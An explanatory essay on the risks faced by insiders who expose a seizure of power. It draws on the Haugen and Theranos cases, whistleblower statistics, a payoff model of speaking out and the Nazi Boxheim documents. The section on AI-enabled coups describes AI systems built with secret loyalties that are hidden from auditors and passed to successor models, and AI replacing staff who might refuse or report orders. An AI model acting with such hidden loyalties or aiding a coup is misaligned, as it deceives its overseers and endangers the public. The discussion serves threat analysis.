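# Whistleblowing when the accused may soon control the state

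## What Haugen, Shultz and Cheung risked, and who vindicated them

A whistleblower is an insider who exposes wrongdoing they know of through their work or their membership in the group responsible. They give evidence to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, police officer, lawmaker, judge or journalist. Lawmakers who wrote whistleblower protections mostly had in mind a dispute between an employee and an organisation, with the state as referee. A tribunal can reverse a dismissal, an agency can inspect the premises and a prosecutor can bring charges. Retaliation against the whistleblower may still be severe, but somebody outside the organisation has the power to stop or punish it.

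That arrangement fails when the wrongdoing is a seizure of power, meaning that someone takes control of a state, or escapes all checks on their rule, by unlawful or illegitimate means. If the attempt succeeds, the accused choose the police chiefs and the judges, and the insider who spoke up faces retaliation that no court, regulator, election or newspaper can stop or punish. Soldiers, party officials and civil servants have faced that risk for as long as there have been coups. Some researchers now ask whether employees of frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, could face it too, because those models may eventually do work that coups have so far needed many willing people to do.

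Most people's picture of whistleblowing comes from companies, though. The names that recur are Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021 with copies of its internal research, and Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratories of the blood-testing company Theranos. Journalists and campaigners tend to tell all three stories as vindication, meaning official or public confirmation that the insider was right, with whatever protection or reward follows. That is close to the truth for Theranos but needs a good deal of qualification for Facebook.

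### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its device could run blood tests reliably on a few drops from a finger. According to Fox Business' *Disgraced Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to commute sentence*, she knew that it could not. Investors valued the company at $9 billion at its height.

Shultz and Cheung both started at Theranos in 2013, soon after university. In the laboratory they saw the company's machines fail quality checks and colleagues throw out readings that did not fit. Doctors and patients were relying on results from those machines. Shultz's grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the company's board. In 2014 the younger Shultz wrote to Holmes, spoke to his grandfather and, under a false name, asked New York State's laboratory regulators about how Theranos tested its own accuracy. Holmes's deputy, Ramesh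 "Sunny" Balwani, sent a contemptuous reply, and Shultz's grandfather believed Holmes. Cheung took her worries to Balwani, without success. Both resigned that spring.

The pressure came a year later, after Shultz and Cheung had talked to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Lawyers for Theranos surprised Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign statements about his contacts with the press. He refused, and his family's legal bills passed $400,000. His father told the court at Holmes's sentencing that Tyler had slept with a knife under his pillow. Cheung got a letter threatening a lawsuit. The envelope had an address on it that she had given to almost nobody, and she concluded that someone was following her. Neither of them still worked at Theranos, but the company could threaten them with litigation that people in their early twenties cannot pay for.

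In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories in the United States. Its inspectors visited Theranos that autumn, while Carreyrou was publishing his first articles. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that failings in its California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea* credits the *Journal*'s investigation with prompting the federal inquiries that followed. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on one count of conspiracy to defraud investors and three counts of wire fraud. The wire fraud counts involved transfers of more than $140 million, according to Fox Business.

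Those verdicts do not quite match what Shultz and Cheung had reported. Their complaints concerned patients, and the same jury acquitted Holmes on the counts involving patients. A different jury convicted Balwani that July on every count, including those involving patients. So the laboratory regulator, which had no stake in Theranos and could inspect its premises, confirmed Shultz and Cheung's account most directly.

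### What a president can take back

Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison. In March 2026 he cut the sentence to 123 months under a newer guideline that applies retroactively to offenders who, among other conditions, did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) reprints part of the order. Holmes owed about $452 million in restitution to 12 investors, but neither the prosecutors nor the probation office could identify an investor ruined by the loss. Davila wrote that the cut did not diminish the enormity of her crimes. *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) reported in September that officials had approved her move to a halfway house in August 2027.

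In December 2025 Holmes also sought relief outside the courts, asking President Trump to commute her sentence. Voreacos (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to shorten prison sentence for Theranos fraud*, explains that a commutation would free her but leave the restitution and probation in place, while a pardon would remove those too. The White House told him that the president is "the final decider". An appeals court had already refused to overturn her conviction, so only the president could still release her from its consequences.

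No decision on Holmes's request was public by early December 2026. The Office of the Pardon Attorney, the Justice Department unit that handles such petitions, still listed it as pending in the autumn, according to The Daily Beast. At the end of November, Expansión's *You Can See Everything* (2026), an article about a new documentary on Holmes, mentioned the request and reported no answer. On 3 December, Trump signed 63 pardons and commutations. The Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations* (2026), does not name Holmes. She was probably not among the recipients, since reporters would hardly have left out someone so famous, but this is unconfirmed because the White House did not immediately release a full list, according to ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026).

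If Trump does grant clemency, the laboratory agency's findings, Balwani's conviction and everything Carreyrou published would still stand, and nobody would have grounds to say that Shultz and Cheung had been wrong. Clemency would undo only the part of their vindication that depends on punishment. That part matters more in political cases. Trump had already issued a blanket pardon meant to clear the more than 1,500 people charged over the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the people who gave evidence against those defendants saw the results of their testimony undone in a day. Clemency can also help an insider, as it did in 2017, when President Obama commuted the sentence of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who had leaked military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks.

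### Facebook

Haugen was a product manager on a Facebook team that dealt with political misinformation. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. They included research on how Instagram affected teenagers, in which the company's own staff wrote on one slide that the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. She gave the material to the *Wall Street Journal*, to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what listed companies tell investors. In October she gave her name on television and, two days later, testified to a Senate subcommittee.

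Haugen risked a lawsuit over the documents and her career at large technology companies. The public retaliation against her was mild compared with what Theranos had done. Facebook's spokespeople belittled her, saying that she had worked there for less than two years and had attended no decision-making meetings with top executives. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that the coverage misrepresented the company's work. Facebook did not sue. It disputed what the documents meant but did not claim that they were forged. It objected, for instance, that the figure of one in three referred to girls who already had trouble with body image.

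The public record therefore confirms one part of Haugen's account, that the research existed and found roughly what she reported. Her complaints to the SEC also claimed that Facebook had misled its investors by telling them something else. Her lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid later added to these complaints. The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen's lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors* describes two more, which alleged "material misrepresentations and omissions" about the company's efforts against misinformation on covid-19 and climate change.

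The SEC has published no finding on any of them. That is weak evidence, because the agency can look into a tip and drop it without telling the public, and it protects the names of those it rewards. Few tips lead to awards in any case. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to agency figures cited in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Even a senator had to ask the company, by then renamed Meta, about its record with the SEC. In a letter about retaliation against whistleblowers, Grassley (2025) requested a list of every SEC investigation of Meta since 2015, with the basis and outcome of each. Going to the SEC also limited how far Haugen could be vindicated. The agency can punish a company for deceiving shareholders, but whether Instagram harms children is outside its remit, so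 even a finding in her favour would have confirmed only the less important part of what most people took her to be saying.

State officials have come closer to vindicating the other half of Haugen's account. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation of Instagram within weeks of her testimony, and in August 2026, almost five years after she went public, Meta settled with US attorneys general over its child safety features. *After Meta's US settlement, whistleblower more optimistic about child safety* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Haugen called the settlement a great starting point for regulating social media. The settlement spared Meta a verdict in that case, but in March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against the company in other cases over harm to young users. Those verdicts support the broader charge that most people took from her testimony, but they do not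 address her complaint that Meta misled investors. Her vindication is partial, since the agency that received that complaint has published nothing that confirms her account.

### Thirty other cases

Three famous people make a poor sample, and Beri and Baker looked for a better one. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, which leaves Haugen out. For each, they read interviews and press reports, usually for 90 minutes to three hours, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what followed.

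Employers or others retaliated against the whistleblower in 57 to 67% of the cases. The range is due to missing information. The rate is 57% if none of the unclear cases involved retaliation and 67% if all of them did. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30%). Whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43 to 57% of cases and improved it in 17 to 30%. Four of the thirty whistleblowers (13%) received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies. One of the four was Christoph Meili, a night guard at a Swiss bank who saved Holocaust-era records from being shredded in 1997 and then moved to the United States, where Congress gave him residence.

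At least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation before they came forward, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their reports. Half went first to someone inside the organisation. By their last attempt, at least 83% had gone outside it, as Cheung did when she turned from Balwani to a federal agency. At least 87% seem to have acted partly from moral conviction. Beri and Baker tried to correct for the incentive to claim noble motives, but some bias may remain.

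Beri and Baker themselves caution that their sampling has limits. Their lists hold only tips that eventually succeeded, so they leave out insiders who were ignored or kept quiet. The sample also favours famous cases, and nearly three quarters of its cases are American. These biases may push in different directions. Brutal retaliation makes news, which may inflate the 57 to 67% figure. But the missing insiders whose accusations failed may have fared worse, because their employers were never discredited.

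The second gap is much more serious for the question of exposing a coup. The sample covers insiders who win, but the people who most need a forecast are those who may lose. A plotter who takes over the state also gains some control over which stories reach a list of notable whistleblowers.

In 43% of the sample's cases the accused organisation was a government body, and the US National Security Agency appears three times. The sample includes Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, a contractor who leaked an intelligence report in 2017. Both went to prison, which shows that a lawful government can do worse to an insider than any company in the sample did. But each had a court, a defence lawyer and a press free to take their side, and Manning got out early because an elected president commuted her sentence.

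### The AI-enabled coup

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought's explanation is that a plotter must persuade soldiers to join, and soldiers in these countries stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Anyone the plotter approaches may refuse or reveal the plot.

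An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which advanced AI does work that would otherwise need many willing people. The likeliest leaders, on Forethought's account, are heads of state, military officials and the heads of frontier AI projects. Where the leader already holds high office lawfully, the result is a self-coup. Forethought names three developments that would raise the risk:

- **AI workforces loyal to a leader.** A government or an army could replace its staff with AI systems that obey one person. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for cases where the two conflict. In some of those cases the robots would carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.
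- **Secret loyalties.** Developers could build a system that appears to serve its owner while working for somebody else. A chief executive who had already replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, until some descendant was running military equipment.
- **Exclusive access to capabilities.** A handful of people could keep the strongest systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy to themselves. With a large enough lead they might break into an army's autonomous weapons, or build their own in secret.

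These developments reinforce each other. For example, exclusive access makes it easier to hide a secret loyalty from auditors, because the auditors would have weaker tools than the people they audit.

Forethought says that all three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies have put AI into key positions. Sceptics can fairly question that second condition, because armies are cautious buyers. Forethought replies that competition between states and the pressure of a crisis could rush them, and that a coup has often needed only a few battalions. It supports this with scenarios but doesn't estimate their probability, and they are best read as a list of what would have to go wrong.

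Forethought observes that AI could develop weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow", and that software could replace government employees who might refuse an order or report it, leaving fewer possible witnesses. Yet Forethought also judged that, with the technology of 2025, building a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult because it takes a great deal of technical work. If so, some engineers would, for a time, still be in a position to notice such a plot. Because they would be few, the plotters could easily identify them, but each one's evidence would also count for more. Whether speaking is worth it for such a person depends on the chance that the plot succeeds anyway, which Shultz, Cheung and Haugen could ignore.

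They could leave it out because the people they accused, though influential, had no prospect of governing. Holmes had about as much political protection as a private citizen can get, with two former secretaries of state and a former defence secretary on her board, but laboratory inspectors still came. Zuckerberg's control of most of the votes at Facebook gave him no votes in the Senate. Holmes has had to send her plea for clemency to the Justice Department and wait a year for an answer. After a successful coup, the insider might have to seek clemency from the person they had accused.

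## The insider's choice as a calculation

An insider who learns of a planned seizure of power has to choose between exposure and silence before anyone knows how the attempt will end. Suppose she is an army officer or an engineer, and her superiors mean to take over the state. She speaks or she doesn't, and the attempt then fails or succeeds, which makes four possible outcomes. Eight quantities are enough to compare them:

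- q0 is the chance that the seizure fails if she stays silent.
- q1 is the chance that it fails if she speaks.
- V is what vindication is worth to her if she speaks and the attempt fails, less whatever she suffered in the meantime, such as dismissal or legal bills.
- L is the retaliation she suffers if she speaks, the attempt succeeds and the new rulers know that it was her.
- d is the chance that they find out.
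- C is the cost of complicity, meaning what she suffers if she stays silent, the attempt fails and investigators learn how much she knew.
- S is what she gains from silence if the attempt succeeds, for instance a secure job under the new rulers.
- D is how much she values the failure of the seizure for its own sake, apart from anything that happens to her.

If she speaks, the attempt fails with probability q1, in which case she gains V from being vindicated and D from the failure itself. If the attempt succeeds, the rulers trace the exposure to her with probability d, and she loses L to their retaliation. The expected value of speaking is therefore q1·(V + D) − (1 − q1)·d·L.

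If she stays silent, the attempt fails anyway with probability q0. She is glad of that but pays for her complicity, which leaves her with D − C. If the attempt succeeds she collects S. On average, silence is worth q0·(D − C) + (1 − q0)·S. She does better to speak if speaking is worth more than silence, which rearranges to:

q1·V + q0·C + (q1 − q0)·D > (1 − q1)·d·L + (1 − q0)·S

The left side contains her reasons to speak and the right side her reasons to keep quiet. D counts only in proportion to q1 − q0, because she would benefit from the plot's failure whether or not she had helped to cause it. An exposure is pivotal if it changes whether the seizure succeeds. She can't know in advance whether hers will be pivotal, but q1 − q0 is the probability that it will be, as long as speaking never helps the plotters. If she is sure that her evidence would change nothing, D gives her no reason to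 speak, however much she cares about democracy.

Haugen, Shultz and Cheung faced a special case of this choice. Nobody at Facebook or Theranos was about to take over the courts, so q0 and q1 both equal 1, the terms containing L and S drop out, and the rule becomes V + C > 0. V can still be negative, and for many whistleblowers it probably was, since speaking up damaged careers in about half of the cases that Beri and Baker studied.

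### A worked example

Suppose that the attempt has an even chance of failing if the insider keeps quiet (q0 = 0.5) and that her evidence would raise this to 0.6. Vindication is worth 10 to her, the harm to her from complicity is 5, the gain from silence is 10, and she values the failure of the seizure at 100. If the plotters win, they have a 90% chance of identifying her. The numbers are illustrative, and the unit is arbitrary because multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor does not change her choice.

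The insider's reasons to speak add up to 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 18.5. Her reasons for silence add up to 0.4 × 0.9 × L + 0.5 × 10, or 0.36·L + 5. If L is 30, which might stand for a ruined career and years of litigation, they total 15.8 and she speaks. If L is 1,000, which might stand for execution or decades in a prison that no judge can inspect, they total 365 and she doesn't. The two sides are equal when L is 37.5, so retaliation only slightly worse than a ruined career is enough to silence her.

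| Situation | Reasons to speak | Reasons for silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 30 | 18.5 | 15.8 | Speaks |
| L = 1,000 | 18.5 | 365 | Silent |
| L = 1,000, but her evidence changes nothing (q1 = 0.5) | 7.5 | 455 | Silent |
| L = 1,000, but d is only 3% | 18.5 | 17 | Speaks |
| L = 1,000, but her evidence is nearly decisive (q1 = 0.99) | 61.4 | 14 | Speaks |

When L is 1,000, speaking can become her better choice again if her anonymity is good enough to bring d below about 3.4%. It can also do so if her evidence is strong enough to stop the plot almost by itself. With d still at 90%, q1 has to reach about 94%, because she would then rarely suffer L.

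Larger rewards have much less effect. Vindication would have to be worth about 588, nearly sixty times the original figure, to outweigh an L of 1,000. The SEC awards that a few whistleblowers receive can make up for a lost career, but an insider would receive one only if the plot failed.

The rule slightly understates the case for speaking anonymously, because an insider who speaks and is never found out would also keep her job under the new rulers and so get S. Including this raises the break-even value of d from about 3.4% to about 4.3%, which hardly changes the result.

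### How often seizures fail

An even chance of failure is a reasonable starting point for a military coup. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register kept at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. So 46% of the attempts that plotters launched failed. Adding the conspiracies, which an earlier Cline Center release describes as "thwarted", raises the figure to 59%. But 59% is a poor estimate of q0, because somebody may have thwarted those plots by talking. The register also omits undiscovered plots that the plotters abandoned.

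The average covers large differences between countries. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, said in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that about half of the coup attempts of the Cold War succeeded. Well-organised dictatorships and mature democracies hardly ever have coup attempts, and the vulnerable regimes are those in between. Singh says nobody knows quite why, but he raises the possibility that strong institutions catch plots early. An insider in a country with strong institutions could start from a q0 much higher than 0.5.

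Self-coups seem to fail less often. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a count of 106 attempts between 1945 and 2020, of which 86 succeeded, so q0 is about 0.2. The count may overstate the success rate, since a president who tries to weaken the courts and gives up looks much like an ordinary politician who lost a dispute. Still, if q0 is 0.2 and the insider's evidence in the worked example again adds ten percentage points, her reasons to speak come to 14 and her reasons for silence to 26.9, even when L is only 30. With the same evidence and courage, she would expose a general but keep quiet about a president.

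### Coups as coordination

The insider can't work out q1 from the facts of the plot alone, because it depends mostly on what other people do once they have her evidence, and that depends on what they expect from one another. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) develops this argument for soldiers, using data on coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana.

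Earlier writers compared a coup to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or to an election, which the more popular side wins. Singh thinks it is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts the three views. Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had mattered little when they chose a side. They did not want to end up with the losers, and they feared starting a civil war against their own comrades.

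Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, explains the logic of a coup in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers may hate a government and still obey it, because each expects the others to arrest anyone who moves against it. They are right to expect this, since the others reason the same way. A plotter has to make them expect the others to support the coup instead. He seizes a radio station, announces that the senior generals are with him, and occupies a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts him, his claim becomes more believable, and officers who would have preferred the old government obey the new one.

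Davidson says a tenth of the army can be enough for a coup because the other nine tenths have no safe way to discover that they agree with one another. Singh calls the technique "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. In one version, which needs no radio station, the plotters call the army's commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed to the coup. Any commander could spoil the effect by objecting, but he would have to do so before knowing whether anyone else would join him.

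Talk can also defeat a coup. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, and on Singh's reading they had far more force than their opponents, the supporters of Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

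Orbach, a military historian, accepts the core of the theory but thinks Singh pushes it too far. Singh's sample begins in 1950, and seven of his eight close studies come from one country. In the attempt on Hitler in July 1944, officers on both sides assumed that the troops would not follow a rebellion while Hitler was alive. Once they learned that he had survived, no claim of general support was credible. In Tokyo in 1936, some generals sympathised with a rebellion by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. In both cases, a shared belief about who had the right to rule determined what everyone expected. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh counts as a near success for good messaging. It collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

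These objections are good news for an insider, because people like the loyal officers in Ghana will act on evidence without first checking what everyone else will do. This makes q1 higher wherever enough of them hold the right posts. But she has to know who they are, and the plotters have had more time than she has to find out.

Her timing also matters. Before a coup begins, nearly everyone still expects the government to win, and officers who receive her evidence can arrest the plotters as a matter of routine. Once the plotters have announced the coup on the radio, the same officers are deciding which side to join. Even if nobody acts on an early warning in time, it may help by disrupting the plotters' timetable. According to the CDA Institute (2022), the 2016 Turkish coup failed mainly because the plotters had to start six hours early after learning that the intelligence services were on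 to them.

The insider's choice depends on how likely she thinks others are to back her. Suppose her evidence changes nothing if nobody backs her (q1 stays at 0.5) and nearly guarantees failure if people do (q1 = 0.99). With the other figures from the worked example and an L of 30, she will speak if she puts the chance of being backed at more than about 16%. With an L of 1,000, she has to be about 90% sure of being backed.

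### Why colleagues do not back a report

An insider's colleagues are usually best placed to back her, but they have their own reasons to hold back. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) explains why, using a mathematical model of hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Three decades of inquiries and legal reforms there have not stopped hospitals from ignoring and punishing staff who report danger to patients. Ercole argues that the reforms protected the person who reports but overlooked the colleagues who decide whether she is believed.

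In the model, a member of staff sees something wrong and decides whether to report it. Each colleague has an imperfect impression of how serious the problem is and, without knowing what the others will do, backs the report, stays out of it, or works against the person who made it. Managers don't observe the problem directly, and they uphold the report only if a large enough share of colleagues back it.

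Backing a report is risky even for a colleague who privately believes it. A witness has to explain where she was and what she did, so her own conduct comes under investigation, whereas nobody looks into a colleague who says nothing. Ercole calls this collective implication. It is worst where the wrongdoing is widespread, because there almost everyone with useful evidence has also gone along with it. Ercole then shows that a colleague will back a report only if the problem looks at least as serious as a certain cutoff:

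cutoff = (1/B)·[k + φH + (s/(1 − s))·Δ]

A colleague who backs a report that managers uphold gets credit B, which grows with the seriousness of the problem. Testifying puts her to trouble k, and exposing her own conduct does her harm φH. Managers need to hear from a share s of colleagues. If they dismiss the report, a colleague who stayed out of it is better off by Δ than one who backed it.

The fraction s/(1 − s) is the odds of failure as judged by a colleague exactly at the cutoff. She has no idea whether the others find the problem more or less serious than she does, so any level of support seems equally likely to her, and she puts the chance of reaching the required share at 1 − s. If managers need to hear from half the staff, the fraction is 1. If they need 80%, it is 4, and if they need 90%, it is 9. The fear of having backed a report that fails can therefore outweigh everything else.

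The formula does not include the original whistleblower's punishment. A law that protects her from dismissal makes her more willing to report but has no effect on her colleagues. In Ercole's model, such a law therefore increases the number of reports but not the number upheld. Threatening managers with legal penalties helps only to the extent that the reports they dismiss are likely to come to light later.

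Ercole also derives that a whistleblower will report only if her chance of being upheld exceeds (punishment + cost of reporting) ÷ (benefit + punishment). With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, she needs to be 77.5% sure of being upheld if the punishment is 30, and 99.1% sure if it is 1,000. As with the insider's rule, the required chance approaches certainty as the punishment grows. Ercole's condition is stricter because it has no D, and so leaves out how much she cares whether the harm stops.

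The model is a piece of theory that Ercole has not fitted to data, and a hospital is not a conspiracy. But the parts that make silence rational in a hospital become stronger in a seizure of power:

- By the time colleagues have evidence worth giving, they may have sat through planning meetings or written some of the code, so testifying could amount to confessing to a serious crime.
- Plotters who win will decide which dismissed warnings ever come to light, so the threat of later exposure, which gives managers and colleagues in Ercole's hospitals some reason to behave well, disappears if the seizure succeeds.
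- Ercole argues that colleagues who support a whistleblower can organise openly, unlike colleagues who conspire against her, because they have nothing to hide. People who organise against plotters do have to hide it.

Ercole's main remedy is an amnesty for colleagues who testify, borrowed from competition law, under which a member of a price-fixing cartel can escape punishment by confessing. This would suit a conspiracy quite well, because a witness needs protection from prosecution only if the plot fails, and in that case the government that promised the amnesty is still in power to honour it. However, the amnesty does not reduce L.

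### How silence fulfils itself

Suppose ten engineers know about a plot, each with the values in the worked example and an L of 1,000. Evidence from one engineer alone raises the plot's chance of failing from 0.5 to 0.6, while evidence from nine or all ten raises it to 0.99.

If each engineer expects the others to keep quiet, each compares 18.5 with 365 and keeps quiet, so their expectations prove correct. If each expects the others to speak, the plot will fail with probability 0.99 whether or not she joins in, so D no longer gives her any reason to speak. She still speaks, because vindication and avoiding complicity are together worth 14.85 to her, and her reasons for silence have shrunk to 9.1. The two cases differ only in what the engineers expect of each other.

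The cooperative outcome is fragile. Suppose that vindication shared among ten people were worth only 5 to each, and that nobody would ever ask the silent ones what they had known. Each engineer would then expect 4.95 from joining and 9.1 from staying silent, and would leave the job to the other nine. If enough of them reasoned this way, the exposure would never happen. The prospect of being held complicit gives people a selfish reason to join an exposure that would probably succeed without them.

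Silence also misleads people outside the group. A prosecutor who hears one accusation and nine denials has good reason to doubt the accuser, even if all nine denied it only out of fear. The damage can last. In Ercole's model, managers move on and their successors inherit files that mark earlier reports as "unsubstantiated" without recording whether anyone investigated them. A new manager who trusts the system takes this as evidence that staff tend to raise false alarms, and is readier to dismiss the next report. A security service that changes its leadership often could come to distrust coup warnings in the same way.

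### How AI could change each term

Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI would make it easier to seize power. Most of their reasons bear on at least one of the insider's eight quantities. The systems they describe do not yet exist in that form, and nobody has observed any of these effects in a real attempt. Inferring an insider's odds from a plotter's advantages often goes beyond what the researchers claim.

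AI would probably lower q0, the chance that the plot fails by itself. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave power back because so many people had stopped cooperating with it. A ruler who could replace those people with AI systems would not need their cooperation. Davidson also thinks it would be enough for 10% of an army's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

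q1 depends on when the insider speaks out. While a secret loyalty is still software in a laboratory, one engineer's evidence could start an audit that finds it, and the exposure might well be pivotal. In Singh's account, words can defeat a coup because soldiers hear them and hesitate, as they did in Moscow in 1991. Exposure therefore loses much of its force once the software runs weapons, since machines that simply follow their owner's orders will not desert because of a broadcast.

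The insider may also have little time. Forethought expects that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, so a plot might take less time than a court needs to schedule a hearing. Evidence that would have been decisive a few months earlier might then be useless.

Closer monitoring of staff would raise d, and so would having fewer people who know about the plot. An insider is sometimes safer when many others could have leaked. If the plotters know only that someone in a group leaked, and punish one member at random, the insider in the worked example is safe enough to speak in a group of 30 or more, since one in 30 is just under 3.4%. In a group of five, her risk is 20%. A large group would not protect her from rulers willing to punish all 30, as rulers who face no courts might be. Forethought expects that AI systems loyal to a head of state could increase surveillance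 and help target political opponents, so the rulers might not have to guess who leaked.

L could grow because the rulers would last longer. Leaders who carried out self-coups stayed in power for an average of about 10.8 years afterwards, according to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. A prisoner or an exile could reasonably hope to outlive such a regime. Forethought warns that AI might let the leaders of a coup hold power indefinitely, and that a country far enough ahead in AI might come to dominate the others, which would leave an exile with nowhere to go. This is the most speculative of the arguments, since it assumes both a successful coup and a very large technological lead. If it is right, even very good anonymity might not be enough, because the rulers would have unlimited time to find out who spoke.

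The effect on S, the gain from silence, gives more hope that insiders will speak. Plotters normally reward supporters because they need them, but Forethought points out that a ruler with loyal AI could afterwards replace even his closest allies. An insider who understood this would expect little from keeping quiet, and might expect to suffer with everyone else. If S falls from 10 to 0, the right side of the rule, which measures her reasons for silence, drops only from 365 to 360. But if life under the new rulers would be as bad for her as their revenge, so that S is −1,000, the right side becomes negative and she speaks. The prospect of very harsh rule can therefore lead insiders to speak, provided that they foresee it.

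C might also rise a little because, if the plot failed, the same computer records that would help a plotter find a leaker could show a prosecutor who had known about it.

### People who do not calculate

Many people who expose wrongdoing would say they never made such a calculation. Beri and Baker's cases partly support them, since moral conviction seems to have played a part in most. Someone who thinks she has a duty to report a coup may feel insulted by the suggestion that she was weighing vindication against prison.

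The rule doesn't require anyone to do arithmetic or to be selfish. It already includes concern for the country, as D. In the worked example with an L of 1,000, D would have to rise from 100 to more than 3,565 before the insider spoke, because her evidence is unlikely to be pivotal and D therefore counts at only a tenth of its value. A sense of duty isn't discounted in this way, because a person can feel bound to tell the truth even when it will change nothing. It adds a fixed amount to the left side, which would have to be about 347 for her to speak. Some people do have convictions that strong, and the calculation doesn't apply to the few who would speak whatever the retaliation. For everyone else, retaliation still counts, but conviction raises the amount needed to silence them.

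An insider's principles can also give her reason to stay silent. Rulers who face no courts can punish her children or colleagues as well as her, and a conscientious person will give that more weight than her own safety. Plotters have reason to hide their plans from people known for their scruples, so the insiders who have the evidence are likely to be those with the lowest D and the weakest sense of duty.

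## Germany 1931 to 1933: Wilhelm Schäfer and the Boxheim documents

In November 1931 Wilhelm Schäfer, a Nazi politician in the German state of Hesse, gave the police decrees that Werner Best, a young judge in the same party, had drafted for taking over the state. Within two years the Nazis governed Germany, Best commanded the Hesse police and Schäfer was dead. Schäfer's evidence was genuine, and the authorities had it fourteen months before Hitler became chancellor, but it changed very little.

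Chancellor Heinrich Brüning governed Germany at the time mainly through emergency decrees, which President Paul von Hindenburg issued under Article 48 of the constitution. The Nazi Party was already the second largest in the national parliament, and its paramilitary force, the SA, fought opponents in the streets. In September 1930 Hitler had promised to seek power only by legal means. Politicians who wanted to ban his party had to disprove this promise, which others had to believe in order to work with him.

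### What Best drafted

Leading Nazis in Hesse met several times in the summer of 1931 at the Boxheim, a farm near Lampertheim that gave the documents their name. Best wrote his drafts on 5 August. He imagined that a communist rising had swept away the national and state governments and that the SA had then defeated the communists. In his draft proclamation, he compared the situation to November 1918, when a revolution had ended the monarchy, and declared that the SA's leaders had "the right and the duty" to seize the "orphaned" power of the state. He left the wording open in places so that whoever used the text could fill in the armed group and the circumstances.

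SA commanders would replace the ministries, and resistance would in principle carry the death penalty. Best also provided that:

- the SA would shoot anyone who kept a weapon for more than 24 hours, and any official who went on strike or committed sabotage;
- courts-martial would sit "to avoid the appearance of arbitrariness";
- the new rulers would lock up political opponents in concentration camps as a precaution;
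- households would hand over food on demand, nobody could sell it, and private income would cease until further notice;
- everyone over 16 would owe labour service, and the right to food would depend on performing it. Jews could not serve, so they would get no rations.

Best sent the drafts to the party's regional and national offices in August and September. They attracted little interest, and Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, later dismissed the affair as a schoolboy prank.

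### How the papers reached the police

Schäfer had attended several of the Boxheim meetings, so he knew about the plans firsthand. Historians say he had slowly moved away from the party and then fallen out with Best personally. Best forced him to give up his seat in the Hesse parliament, accusing him of giving the party a false account of his career. Schäfer then left the party and took the papers to the police in Frankfurt on 25 November.

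Resentment must have played some part in Schäfer's disclosure, and conscience may have too. The quarrel also left him with less to lose by speaking out, because Best had already ended Schäfer's career in the party. But it made him a poor witness, since his own party had just accused him of lying about his past. If Schäfer had lacked supporting evidence, Best could have called him a forger with a grudge.

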